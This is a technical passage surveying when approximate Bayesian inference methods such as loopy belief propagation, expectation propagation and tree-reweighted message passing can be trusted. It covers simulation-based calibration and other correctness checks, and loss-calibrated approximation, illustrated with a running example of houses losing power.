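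A user can rule this out before running the program. Mooij and Kappen (2005), in *On the properties of the Bethe approximation and loopy belief propagation*, state a condition under which the algorithm converges to a unique fixed point from any starting messages. If every variable has d neighbours and every link has strength w, the condition is

(d − 1) × (w − 1)/(w + 1) < 1

For the four houses, this means w < 3, and the trouble starts at exactly w = 3. When link strengths vary, the user computes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix instead. The condition doesn't depend on the variables' own weights, so observing a phone call cannot make it fail. But meeting the condition does not guarantee accuracy. On the triangle, where d = 2, it holds for every w, including w = 100.

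When the condition fails, the program may still converge, and Heskes proved that any stable fixed point it finds is a local minimum of the Bethe free energy. But a local minimum is not always a stable fixed point. In an example with four variables, plain belief propagation cycles forever, even when each update moves only a tenth of the way. A slower *double-loop* algorithm is guaranteed to converge and finds a minimum, but belief propagation moves away from it. Heskes and others have noticed that the Bethe approximation tends to be poor in such cases, but he knew of no convincing explanation.

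When message passing has several fixed points, the starting messages can determine which one it reaches. In *Local stability of Belief Propagation algorithm with multiple fixed points*, Martin, Lasgouttes and Furtlehner (2012) give a condition for each fixed point to be stable, in terms of the graph and the beliefs at that fixed point. They mention that some applications deliberately use multiple fixed points to store different patterns.

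Adjusting the weights often cannot make the beliefs correct. Xaq Pitkow, Yashar Ahmadian and Ken Miller showed this in 2011, and they called the marginals that belief propagation can never produce "unbelievable". The four houses at w = 2 are an example. Each has lost power with probability 1/2, and each pair agrees with probability 0.778, but belief propagation gives 1/2 and 0.667. The true values are a fixed point only at w = 3.5, where that fixed point is unstable and the program instead ends with a probability of 8/9 or 1/9 for each house.

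### Why it works for error-correcting codes

The best-known success of belief propagation is in decoding messages sent over a noisy channel. In a *low-density parity-check* (LDPC) code, the sender chooses the bits so that certain small groups each contain an even number of ones. The receiver runs belief propagation to work out which bits the sender probably sent. 5G mobile phones do this. Decoders for turbo codes, which were invented in the 1990s and came close to the theoretical limit for any code, use an equivalent algorithm.

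These graphs are full of loops, but their performance can be calculated. Suppose the channel deletes a fraction ε of the bits, each bit belongs to three groups, and each group has six bits. A group can restore a missing bit if it has the other five. A bit remains missing from one group's point of view if the channel deleted it and neither of its other two groups can restore it. If x is the share of messages from bits to groups that are still blank, the next round gives

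new x = ε × (1 − (1 − x)⁵)²

When ε is below about 0.429, x falls to zero and the receiver recovers almost everything. When ε is 0.45, x stops falling at about 0.36. No code with the same redundancy could handle an ε above 0.5.

This calculation treats the incoming messages as independent, which is correct on a tree. Short loops are rare in a long code with random connections, so the surroundings of almost every bit form a tree for any fixed number of rounds. Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke extended the analysis to other kinds of noise in 2001. The guarantee covers typical codes and typical noise as the code length grows.

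The engineers choose the graph, know the statistics of the noise fairly well, and need the right bits rather than accurate probabilities. The receiver can also detect most failures by counting the ones in each group. Other users of belief propagation can seldom reproduce these conditions.

### A test on medical networks

In 1998 the coding theorist Robert McEliece and two colleagues conjectured that the success of turbo codes was a special case of undiscovered general theorems about belief propagation. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999) tested the algorithm on four networks unrelated to codes and compared its beliefs with exact marginals.

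| Network | What it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Layers like those in image analysis, random tables | Converged in 10.2 rounds on average |
| toyQMR | Small random networks of diseases and symptoms | Converged in 8.65 rounds on average |
| ALARM | Monitoring of patients in intensive care | Converged in 14.55 rounds on average |
| QMR-DT | About 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Oscillated in all four cases |

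On the first three networks, the beliefs were close to the exact marginals. On QMR-DT, nearly every belief alternated between two quite different values, and the exact marginal did not always lie between them.

In QMR-DT a typical disease has a prior probability of about one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random values between 0 and 1, the algorithm converged in all four cases and gave accurate answers. When they gave the small toy networks low priors, those networks began to oscillate. The size of QMR-DT was therefore not the cause of its oscillations. They suspected that the cause was unusual data, since many positive findings are unlikely when diseases are rare, but unusual data did not cause oscillations in PYRAMID.

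Simple repairs did not work. Averaging the two values gave very poor results. Mixing each new message with the previous one stopped the oscillation in three of the four cases, but some of the resulting beliefs were badly wrong.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the algorithm gives a surprisingly good approximation when it converges, and that convergence might therefore serve as a test of whether to trust it. Failure to converge is good evidence of a problem, but their own repaired runs and the triangle show that convergence is much weaker evidence of accuracy. At w = 100, message passing on the triangle meets their convergence criterion after about thirty rounds, with a belief of 0.998.

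QMR-DT also shows why people wanted an approximation. Ng and Jordan report in *Approximate inference algorithms for two-layer Bayesian networks* that a standard exact method would need tables over more than 150 yes/no variables at once. A variational method designed for this network gave accurate answers within a second.

### Models with a proven result

If all the variables are jointly normal and belief propagation converges, its means are exact, however many loops the graph has. Its variances are usually wrong when there are loops. For example, suppose three variables are connected in a triangle, each with variance 1 given the other two, and each pair has correlation 0.4 given the third. The true variance of each variable is 2.14, but belief propagation gives 1.67 and a mean-field approximation gives 1.

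Nicholas Ruozzi proved in 2012 that for *attractive* models of yes/no variables, in which every link favours agreement, the Bethe estimate of the evidence never exceeds the true value Z, whatever the variables' own weights. The triangle's 97.5 is therefore a sound lower bound on 108, and a tighter one than the mean-field bound of 75.8. At w = 100 the Bethe bound is 2.0 million, and Z is 3.0 million. The theorem doesn't bound the error in the marginals.

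*Tree-reweighted* message passing, due to Martin Wainwright, Tommi Jaakkola and Alan Willsky, gives an upper bound on Z for any model of this kind, attractive or not. It multiplies the mutual information of each link by the share of *spanning trees* that contain the link. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the variables without forming a loop. The triangle has three spanning trees, each of which omits one link, so every share is 2/3.

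The bound holds for two reasons. For given marginals, the entropy formula of any single tree is at least the true entropy, so an average over trees is too. The program also maximises over all locally consistent beliefs, which include every set of true marginals, so the maximum cannot be lower than it would be over the true marginals alone. Every local optimum of the problem is global, although the message updates may need damping to converge.

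On the triangle at w = 3, Z is between the Bethe value of 97.5 and the upper bound of 114.8. The tree-reweighted belief for the first house is 0.659 at w = 3 and 0.667 at w = 100. It is accurate at w = 100 because subtracting two thirds of each mutual information leaves the entropy of one house instead of none. No theorem establishes that these beliefs are generally close to the marginals, but a user can still get a guaranteed interval for the probability that the first house is yes by bounding Z with that house fixed to yes and then to no.

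### Expectation propagation

Messages about continuous quantities can be curves too complicated to store. *Expectation propagation*, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, replaces each factor with a simple one, usually a normal curve. To improve a simple factor, the program removes it from the current approximation, puts the exact factor in its place, and finds the mean and variance of the result. It then chooses a new simple factor that gives the whole approximation the same mean and variance. It repeats this for each factor until the factors stop changing. When the variables are yes/no and the approximation treats them as independent, the procedure reduces to belief propagation.

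Suppose the prior is a standard normal and a single observation shows only that the quantity is positive. The method returns a normal curve with the exact posterior mean of 0.80 and variance of 0.36, but it gives about 9 per cent probability to negative values. With many observations, the factors' approximations depend on one another, and neither convergence nor accuracy is guaranteed in general. Guillaume Dehaene and Simon Barthelmé proved in 2015 that under fairly strict conditions, including log-concave factors, the error in the method's mean shrinks faster than the Laplace approximation's as data accumulate.

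### Adding the loops back

Physicists have recently revived belief propagation for *tensor networks*, which are collections of linked tables whose combined sum plays the role of Z. In quantum physics, the table entries can be negative or complex. Much of this work is on correcting the Bethe value by adding terms for the loops.

On the triangle at w = 3, the correction is a single term, and 97.5 + 10.5 = 108. A larger model has a term for every combination of loops. Midha and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Belief Propagation*, explain why adding up the small loops first often fails. A grid of 30 × 30 variables has hundreds of thousands of ways to choose two separate unit squares and over a hundred million ways to choose three, so the number of terms can grow faster than their sizes shrink. They expand ln Z instead, where only connected groups of loops contribute. On the triangle, with s = 0.108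 as before, this gives

ln Z = ln 97.5 + s − s²/2 + s³/3 − …

If the contribution of a loop falls fast enough with its length, the error of this expansion provably falls exponentially with the size of the groups included. On a square grid, the corrections helped most where belief propagation was worst. Belief propagation predicts that the whole grid starts to align at w = 2, but the true value is 2.41, and its estimates are poor around and between these points.

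Another approach, used by Sim, Park and colleagues in *Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction* (2026), is to sample the loops at random. For attractive models without individual weights, every loop term is positive, so they treat the terms as probabilities and run a Markov chain over sets of loops. They estimate the correction from how often the chain visits the state with no loops. They describe the estimate as unbiased for links of any strength, but, as usual with a finite run, it may be unclear whether the chain has mixed. For attractive models, Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair proved in 1993 that a related chain mixes in polynomial time if the variables' own weights all favour the same value.

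Midha and Zhang's theorem requires a fixed point and loop terms that shrink quickly, neither of which a user can easily confirm. *Algorithmic Locality of Quantum Tensor Network Belief Propagation* (Midha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives both from a property of the individual tables, for a class of quantum states. The parameter ε measures how strongly a table's outgoing messages can depend on the incoming ones, and a user can compute it one table at a time. If no table has more than Δ neighbours and ε is below 1/(2Δ − 1), which is 1/7 on a square grid, the fixed point is unique and the program finds it quickly. Below a second, smaller threshold, the corrected algorithm computes the total sum in polynomial time, with a relative error that shrinks as a power of the number of tables. Changing one table then affects only the messages near it. Belief propagation often works well above these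 thresholds. Above a much higher threshold, however, computing the sum is so hard in the worst case that Midha and colleagues do not expect belief propagation to approximate it well.

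## Can correctness be tested from the outside?

Most of the guarantees so far come from proofs about algorithms. The conditions of these proofs are often hard to check, and the proofs do not cover coding mistakes. Running the finished program on cases with known answers can avoid both problems. For most models nobody can compute the exact posterior, even for simulated data, but whoever simulates the data knows the true values of the unknowns. That is enough to test how the program behaves on average.

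One simulated dataset is not enough to test whether a program is correct. Suppose a tester picks a true value, simulates data from it and checks whether the program's 95 per cent interval contains that value. A correct program's interval misses the value about one time in twenty, while an interval that is ten times too wide almost never misses. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore recommend running many simulations, with the true values drawn from the prior.

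### Ranking the true value

Their test, *simulation-based calibration*, goes as follows:

1. Draw true values for the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the likelihood, using those values.
3. Run the program on the data to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Choose a *test quantity*, such as one of the unknowns, and count how many of the 99 draws give it a lower value than the true one. This count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to 99.
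5. Repeat many times, and check that all 100 ranks occur about equally often.

A correct program passes because the true value has each of the 100 possible ranks with probability 1/100. The first two steps produce the pair (θ, y) with probability p(θ) p(y | θ), which equals p(y) p(θ | y) by Bayes' rule. This is equivalent to drawing the data first and then drawing θ from the exact posterior. A correct program's 99 draws also come from that posterior, so given the data, the true value and the 99 draws are 100 independent draws from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on.

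With 1,000 repetitions and the ranks grouped into 20 bins of five rank values each, each bin should hold about 50 ranks. Allowing for chance variation, 99 per cent of the counts should fall between roughly 33 and 69.

The shape of the histogram can show what is wrong. If the program's posteriors are too narrow, the true value too often falls at the extremes. For example, the mean-field approximation to two normal variables with correlation 0.9 gives each a standard deviation of 0.436 instead of 1. The five lowest and five highest ranks should together occur 10 per cent of the time, but they occur about 47 per cent of the time. Posteriors that are too wide concentrate the ranks in the middle, and posteriors that are too low shift them upwards. Correlation between successive draws of a Markov chain also causes peaks at both ends, so users keep only widely spaced draws.

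John Geweke published an earlier test in 2004. It alternates between drawing the unknowns given the data and drawing the data given the unknowns. If the program is correct, the unknowns follow the prior in the long run. But this alternation is itself a Markov chain, and Talts and colleagues note that it converges slowly. In 2006, Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin avoided that chain by computing the fraction of the program's draws that fall below the true value. Their test assumed this fraction could take any value between 0 and 1, but a finite number of draws allows only certain values. When Talts and colleagues applied the test to a simple regression in Stan, a widely used inference program that is very accurate for such models, it wrongly indicated serious errors, which using ranks instead of fractions fixed.

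### A program that ignores the data

Suppose a program ignores the data and always returns draws from the prior. The true value also comes from the prior, so all 100 numbers are again independent draws from one distribution, and the program passes.

For example, in the triangle of houses, suppose a call comes from the first house with probability 0.8 if its power is out and 0.4 if it is on. The correct probability of an outage there is 2/3 after a call and 1/4 after no call. The program that ignores the data gives 1/2 in both cases. Its ranks are too high after a call and too low after no call, and the two errors cancel exactly.

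Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this blind spot disappears if the test quantity depends on the data as well as the unknowns, although they list several papers that treat the blind spot as unavoidable. They recommend using the likelihood, p(y | θ). On the triangle, the first house's true state has the higher likelihood 70 per cent of the time, but a draw from the prior has it only half the time. The true value's rank is therefore too high on average.

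The table also includes the coding mistake from the first section, in which someone swaps the two weights for the call. That program gives 1/3 after a call and 3/4 after no call. Each number is how many times a single rank occurs in 10,000 repetitions, and the correct value is 100. With yes/no variables, many draws tie with the true value, so the test places the true value at random among the tied draws, as Modrák and colleagues propose.

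| Program | Test quantity | Lowest ranks | Middle ranks | Highest ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Either | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the data | First house | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the data | Likelihood | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Swapped weights | First house | 150 | 43 | 133 |
| Swapped weights | Likelihood | 43 | 43 | 240 |

The swapped program would pass Geweke's test if the tester looked only at the first house, because its answers average 1/2, the same as the prior. Simulation-based calibration is a different check from comparing the prior with the average posterior, though many papers describe it as that comparison. Modrák and colleagues prove that each check can miss errors the other finds.

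In experiments on a normal model with three observations, the likelihood needed only a handful of simulations to expose a program that ignored all the data, and about 20 to expose one that ignored a single observation. When the program ignored one observation out of twenty, the overall likelihood barely showed the error after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored observation alone showed it fairly quickly. The likelihood is not always the best choice. In a Stan program with an exponent that was off by one, it took much longer to reveal the mistake than one of the unknowns did.

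In theory, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the program's is a test quantity that detects every error, but computing it requires the exact posterior. Practical tests use a few other quantities. Modrák and colleagues could construct wrong programs that pass when the test quantities are just the individual unknowns, but they found that the programs that still passed became increasingly contrived as they added quantities.

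Passing the test is evidence that the program's uncertainty is right on average over datasets the model would generate, for the quantities tested. The number of repetitions limits the strength of this evidence. The test can't show whether the model fits the world, because every dataset in it comes from the model. If a program fails, the fault may be in the simulator, the model's code or the algorithm.

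### Testing near the observed data

An average over the whole prior may not show how well the program works on one dataset. The program may be wrong only in a small region that contains the user's data, or only in regions that don't matter to the user. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws the true values from the posterior given the observed data. It simulates new data from each value, runs the program on the observed and new data together, and ranks the true value as before. This works because the posterior given the observed data is the correct prior for the new data.

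The first case study is a model of 50 groups with five observations each, written in two mathematically equivalent versions. One describes each group's mean directly, and the other describes its offset from the overall mean. With 500 repetitions, the original test detected no problems in either version, while the new test detected problems in each version on one of two datasets. The direct version overestimated the differences between groups when these were small, and the offset version had trouble when they were large. Standard convergence diagnostics also gave warnings but did not show the direction or size of the error.

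The second case study models the numbers of hare and lynx pelts collected in Canada between 1900 and 1920. The original test showed a possible problem, which came from implausible values that the broad prior allowed. The new test found no problem near the real data. It also completed 500 repetitions in 2.5 hours, while the original needed 6.5 hours for 250. The third study applied the new test to neural networks, where it flagged errors that the original had missed.

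The program has to use the observed data twice, once to produce the true values and once in the final inference. Gelman had suggested a version that uses only the new data in the final inference, and *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2024) shows why it fails. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior, each observation is θ plus standard normal noise, and the observed value is 2. The posterior then has mean 1. An exact program that uses only the new observation shrinks its estimate towards the prior mean of 0, so the estimate is too low by 0.5 on average, or 0.7 posterior standard deviations. If the program uses both observations, its average error is zero.

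Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model's code is correct. They consider it very unlikely that a biased program would stay consistent with itself as data are added, but this can happen on the triangle. Suppose the links are so strong that a Gibbs sampler started at all-no never leaves that state. It then produces all-no for every true state and every posterior draw, so every rank is a tie broken at random and the sampler passes. A program that leaves out the link between the second and third houses also passes, because it updates its wrong prior correctly. The original test detects both mistakes because its true states come from the correct prior.

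### Pass or fail, or how far off?

In his blog post *Simulation-based calibration*, Gelman objects that the method tests a hypothesis everyone knows to be false. Hardly any sampler is exact, and an inexact one can pass only if the test has too few repetitions to detect the error.

Suppose a program's answers are always too low by a tenth of a posterior standard deviation, which may not matter in practice. With 99 draws, the average rank is about 52.3 instead of 49.5. After 100 repetitions the average has a standard error of 2.9, so the program will usually pass. After 10,000 repetitions the standard error is 0.29, so the program is almost certain to fail.

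Gelman would prefer to measure how far off the program is. He has in mind something like R-hat, which nobody expects to equal exactly 1. He tentatively suggests subtracting the true value from the program's mean and dividing by the program's standard deviation. For a correct program, the resulting scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over many simulations. For the mean-field approximation with correlation 0.9, their standard deviation is 2.29, and the error bars should indeed be 2.29 times as wide.

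Cai and colleagues use such scores to correct the program. They run it on many simulated datasets, calculate the standard deviation of the scores, and stretch the program's draws around their mean by that factor. In a test where they deliberately made the posterior three times too narrow, the method gave a factor of 3.08. For a variational approximation to the eight-schools example, it gave 2.48, and the adjusted 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 95.8 per cent of the time.

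The adjusted intervals still differ from the exact posterior's. Widening by a factor of about 2 would have matched the true spread, but the adjustment widens them further to make up for the program's means, which were also off by varying amounts. The adjusted intervals are right on average over the prior, but for any one dataset they may be too wide and in the wrong place.

### Estimating the distance to the posterior

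For simulated data, the true value is an exact draw from the posterior. Simulation-based calibration relies on this fact, which can also be used to bound a distance. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) uses the exact draw to bound the evidence from above.

*Annealed importance sampling* draws a state from the prior and moves it through a series of distributions that gradually bring in the data, keeping track of a weight. The final weight averages to exactly Z, the marginal likelihood. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the log weight is at most ln Z on average. It exceeds ln Z by more than b with probability below e⁻ᵇ. Running the same steps backwards from an exact posterior draw gives an upper bound on ln Z of the same kind.

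The gap between these bounds also limits the error of the draws. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, prove that the average gap is at least KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q), where q is the distribution of the sampler's output and p is the posterior. They tested this bound on small grids where they could compute the true divergence. Where the sampler worked well, the bound was 0.07 and the true value was 0.005. On two grids where the sampler moved poorly between peaks, the bounds were 2.31 and 1.18, close to the true values of 1.84 and 1.09.

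On the triangle at w = 100, when the mean-field approximation is stuck near all-no, its own draws don't reveal the error, but the exact draw often does. In two thirds of simulations with a phone call, the true state is all-yes. That state has a weight of 2 million, but the approximation gives it a probability of about one in 500 billion. The log of the ratio of weight to probability is about 41, so a single such draw is enough to expose the error.

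The method also revealed a bug in WebPPL, a small probabilistic programming language. Grosse and colleagues saw an upper bound well below the lower bound and traced this to how the language sampled from a multivariate normal distribution.

The proof covers only simulated data, because real data do not come with an exact posterior draw. For a real dataset, Grosse and colleagues fit the model, simulate similar data from the fitted settings and measure the error on the simulated data. They then check that the lower bounds for the real and simulated data level off at a similar rate, a check they describe as heuristic.

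*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) makes a different compromise by working on real data but comparing the program with a slower, trusted algorithm instead of the exact posterior. It estimates the sum of the KL divergences in each direction between the two algorithms' output distributions. This requires the probability that each algorithm would produce a given output, which is hard to compute for a sampler because many sequences of random choices can lead to the same output. AIDE estimates this probability by sampling sequences that could have produced the output. On average, the resulting estimate of the divergence is at least as large as the true value.

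In one experiment, AIDE showed that a sampler had missed one of two peaks, although estimates of the evidence suggested that it had nearly converged. In another, sampling from the prior gave about the right expected number of clusters, but AIDE still identified it as inaccurate. But AIDE is not yet practical for ordinary MCMC, because there is no good way to reconstruct the random choices behind a given output.

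The trusted algorithm could also be wrong. If both algorithms miss the same peak, the divergence between them can be close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka call this an intrinsically hard problem and expect users to rely on a mix of assumptions and informal tests. For example, a user could first use Grosse and colleagues' method to check the trusted algorithm on simulated data.

### Checking the draws alone

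Some checks need neither simulated data nor a second algorithm. *Stein discrepancies* rely on an identity that holds for any smooth density p on the real line and any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast:

average under p of [f′(x) + f(x) × slope of log p at x] = 0

For suitable functions f, the quantity f′(x) + f(x)s(x) averages to zero under the target distribution, where s(x) is the slope of the log density. The slope does not depend on the normalizing constant Z, so a program can compute this quantity for each draw. For a standard normal, the slope is −x, and choosing f(x) = x gives the condition that 1 − x² averages to zero. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm with step size 0.4 has a long-run variance of 1.111, so its average is −0.111, and the check detects the error. A Stein discrepancy is the largest such deviation from zero over a class of functions f.

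Jackson Gorham and Lester Mackey introduced a measure of this kind in 2015. Grosse and colleagues point out that its strong guarantees require a form of log-concavity, which excludes posteriors with several peaks. Such posteriors are a problem because the slope within one peak contains almost no information about the others. If the posterior has equal normal peaks at −10 and 10, draws from the peak at 10 alone satisfy the identity almost perfectly.

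The *Pareto k-hat* diagnostic is computed from importance ratios, the weights used in importance sampling. A few huge ratios mean that the approximation gives too little probability to some region. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a standard curve to the largest ratios, for example the top 300 out of 10,000. K-hat is the estimate of the curve's shape parameter k, which describes how slowly the tail falls off.

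| k-hat | What to expect from importance sampling |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The ratios have finite variance, and errors shrink at the usual rate |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothing the largest ratios gives usable estimates |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | The fitted tail has no finite mean, and the bias can be large |

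The limit is stricter with fewer draws. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives it as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, where S is the number of draws. The limit is therefore 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,200.

In simple cases k has a formula. For example, if the posterior is exponential with mean m and the approximation is exponential with mean 1, then k = 1 − 1/m. It reaches 0.5 when the approximation is too narrow by a factor of 2, and 0.7 when the factor is about 3.3.

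Some answers can be right even when the value is high. For the normal posterior with correlation 0.9, the mean-field approximation has k = 0.9, and its means are correct although its standard deviations are not. Vehtari and colleagues recommend also computing k-hat for the quantity of interest.

A low k-hat can be more misleading. When the mean-field approximation on the triangle is stuck near all-no, the ratios of its draws are practically equal, so k-hat is low despite the error.

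## Must a correct answer be close to the exact posterior?

Nearly all the guarantees and tests so far are based on how close a program's answers are to the exact posterior. But people usually want a posterior so they can choose an action, fit a model or predict new data. A bad approximation can be good enough for these purposes, and closeness doesn't guarantee success. If the model is wrong, even the exact posterior may lead to bad decisions or predictions.

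### What an error costs

Suppose an electricity company must decide whether to send a crew to a house. A visit has a fixed cost and prevents all the damage that a fault would cause. Sending the crew is cheaper on average when the probability of a fault is above a threshold equal to the cost of the visit divided by the cost of the damage.

| Cost of visit | Damage | Threshold | True probability | Program's answer | Average cost of trusting the program |
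|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £400 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.896 | £0 |
| £260 | £400 | 0.65 | 0.667 | 0.640 | £7 |
| £100 | £1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | £900 |

The first row uses the mean-field answer for the triangle of houses at w = 3. Its error of 0.229 does no harm, because both probabilities are well above the threshold. In the second row, a much smaller error reverses the decision, but the company loses only £7 on average, since the two actions cost almost the same near the threshold. In the third row, which concerns a rare fault that could start a fire, an error of less than 0.001 costs £900.

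In this example, the extra cost is never more than the error in the probability times the damage. If the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.01, the extra cost is at most £4 when the damage is £400 and at most £10,000 when the damage is £1 million.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) proposed choosing the approximation to suit the decision it will inform. In the paper's main example, the operator of a nuclear plant doesn't know the plant's temperature and can either shut it down or keep it running.

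Suppose the posterior over the temperature has two peaks. With probability 0.97 the temperature is close to 300 degrees (standard deviation 10), and with probability 0.03 it is close to 360 (standard deviation 5). The plant melts down above 350 degrees, and a meltdown costs 1,000 times as much as a shutdown. The operator should therefore shut the plant down if the probability of exceeding 350 degrees is above 0.001. Under the exact posterior, that probability is 0.029.

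A normal approximation that minimises KL(q‖p) fits the main peak and puts the probability at about 3 in 10 million. Minimising KL(p‖q) gives the correct mean and variance but still puts the probability at only 0.0004. With either approximation, the operator keeps the plant running. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 would describe the posterior less well but would lead to the right decision.

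Lacoste-Julien and colleagues measure an approximation q by its effect on the decision:

loss divergence = (expected loss of the action that q recommends) − (expected loss of the best action)

Both expectations are under the exact posterior. The divergence is zero whenever the action chosen using q is also the best one under the exact posterior, however inaccurate q is otherwise. KL(p‖q) is the special case in which the action is to report a whole distribution and the loss is the negative log of the density that distribution assigns to the true value.

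Computing the loss divergence requires the exact posterior, so the method uses a substitute. It alternates between fitting q to the posterior, reweighted to favor states in which the current decision does well, and finding the best decision under q.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues found limited support for the method when they tested it on 100 small artificial classification problems. They scored each method from 0, for making the decisions that are optimal under the exact posterior, to 1, for always doing the opposite. When the loss for a false positive was about a fifth of the loss for a false negative, the Laplace approximation scored 0.0099 and the loss-calibrated version 0.0084. Expectation propagation, which ignores the losses, scored 0.0011, so using a better general-purpose approximation lowered the score more than taking the losses into account.

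Later work combined the two ideas. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) adds a factor representing the decision problem to expectation propagation. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) describes a method that maximises expected utility while keeping q reasonably close to the posterior. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes a correction made after inference in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting.

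The case for aiming at the exact posterior is that it can be used for any decision. If the cost of a shutdown changes, the operator can reuse an accurate posterior but may have to refit a loss-calibrated approximation. It can also be hard to tell beforehand which features of the posterior will matter for a task.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2021) give an example of this in *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. In a simple regression, mean-field inference was overconfident about the weights, but its predictions were quite accurate. They also used mean-field networks for *active learning*, in which a program selects the data points it is most uncertain about. After 50 rounds, a network with one hidden layer had a test error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 with randomly chosen points. Exact inference in a closely related model reduced the error to 0.04.

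The network failed because its predictions were never very uncertain between clusters of data, so active learning did not sample the clusters in the middle. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer cannot avoid this if the approximation gives its weights independent normal distributions. Deeper networks can represent the missing uncertainty, but variational inference did not find it in the paper's experiments. With four hidden layers, active learning did about as well as choosing points at random.

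### Learning with a guaranteed approximation

A program can also use inference to learn a model's weights. It predicts an answer, compares it with the correct one, adjusts the weights and repeats. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, by Kulesza and Pereira, shows that learning can fail this way even if every prediction comes with a proven guarantee.

The paper's first example is a triangle of linked variables. The first variable can have label A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. Each link adds its strength to the labelling's score if the two variables it joins have the same label. Only one link can do this at a time, so the best labelling gives the same label to the two variables joined by the strongest link.

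The best labelling is hard to find in large models, so programs often use a *linear programming relaxation*, which allows fractional labels. If every variable takes half of each of its labels, all three links score half their strength at once. The method guarantees that, on this model, this total is at most 3/2 times the best real score.

Suppose the training data contain three inputs, with link strengths (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4), and the correct answer always makes the link of strength 4 agree. The learner can multiply each link's strength by a positive weight. If all the weights are 1, exact inference is always right, but the relaxation never gives a useful answer because it selects the half-and-half labels, which score 5 instead of 4.

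No other weights help. The correct link ranks first on all three inputs only if four times each weight is more than three times any other, so each weight must be more than 3/4 of any other. Let m be the weight of the link with strength 4. That link scores 4m, and the other two together score more than 3 × ¾m + 3 × ¾m = 4.5m. The half-and-half labels therefore score more than 4.25m and win again. The guarantee limits the error in the score, but learning requires the right labels.

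In the second example, suitable weights exist but the learner moves away from them. The model has four variables that all end up either positive or negative. Exact inference answers "positive" when α + β > 0, where α and β are the preferences of two groups of variables. Belief propagation, in a version that looks for the best joint setting, double-counts one group and answers "positive" when α + 1.089β > 0. The training data are:

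| Case | α | β | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | 0.95w₂ | negative |
| 2 | w₂ | 0.95w₁ | positive |

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, belief propagation gets both cases right. After each mistake, the learner, a *perceptron*, changes the weights in the direction that would help if inference were exact. Starting from zero, it gets both cases wrong on every pass, and each pass lowers w₁ by 0.05 and raises w₂ by 0.05. The weights move steadily towards values that suit exact inference but make belief propagation always wrong.

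Kulesza and Pereira also prove that if some weights make the relaxed answers correct by a clear margin, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes. The usual perceptron proof still works because the relaxation is equivalent to exact inference over a larger set of labellings that includes the fractional ones. A slow search over all the weights would also solve the second example, so success depends on whether the learning rule suits the inference method.

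### Two errors that partly cancel

Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, found a case where an inaccurate method helps. A program learns a model from data and then uses it to remove noise from a new observation. Exact inference is too slow for either task, so the program uses the same approximation for both. During learning, it chooses weights that make the *approximate* marginals match the frequencies in the data. The resulting model is wrong even with unlimited data, but it can give better predictions than the true model under the same approximation.

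The triangle of houses shows why. At w = 3 with no phone call, the second and third houses agree with probability 0.833, but belief propagation gives w/(w + 1) = 0.75. A learner that uses belief propagation to match the observed 0.833 therefore picks w = 5, a wrong model on which belief propagation gives the correct probability.

| Quantity | Exact | Belief propagation, true w = 3 | Belief propagation, learned w = 5 | Tree-reweighted, true w = 3 | Tree-reweighted, learned w = 2.92 |
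|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(second = third), no call | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.833 |
| P(second = yes), after the call | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.734 | 0.602 | 0.600 |

The errors cancel exactly only when there is no new information. After the call, belief propagation does much worse on the learned model, because the stronger links make it double-count more. Tree-reweighted message passing hardly changes. Wainwright proves that for methods like tree-reweighted message passing, a small change in the input causes a proportionally small change in the output. The errors therefore still nearly cancel when observations are weak. When an observation is nearly noiseless, errors in inference hardly matter, because the observation already gives the answer.

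On a grid of 64 variables, Wainwright varied the signal strength from 0 to 1. The wrong model gave better predictions than the true model up to a strength of about 0.40, and above that the true model was slightly better. His theorem bounds the loss for strengths between 0 and 1, though he calls the bound rather conservative. When the links between variables were strong, ordinary belief propagation sometimes did worse than ignoring the links.

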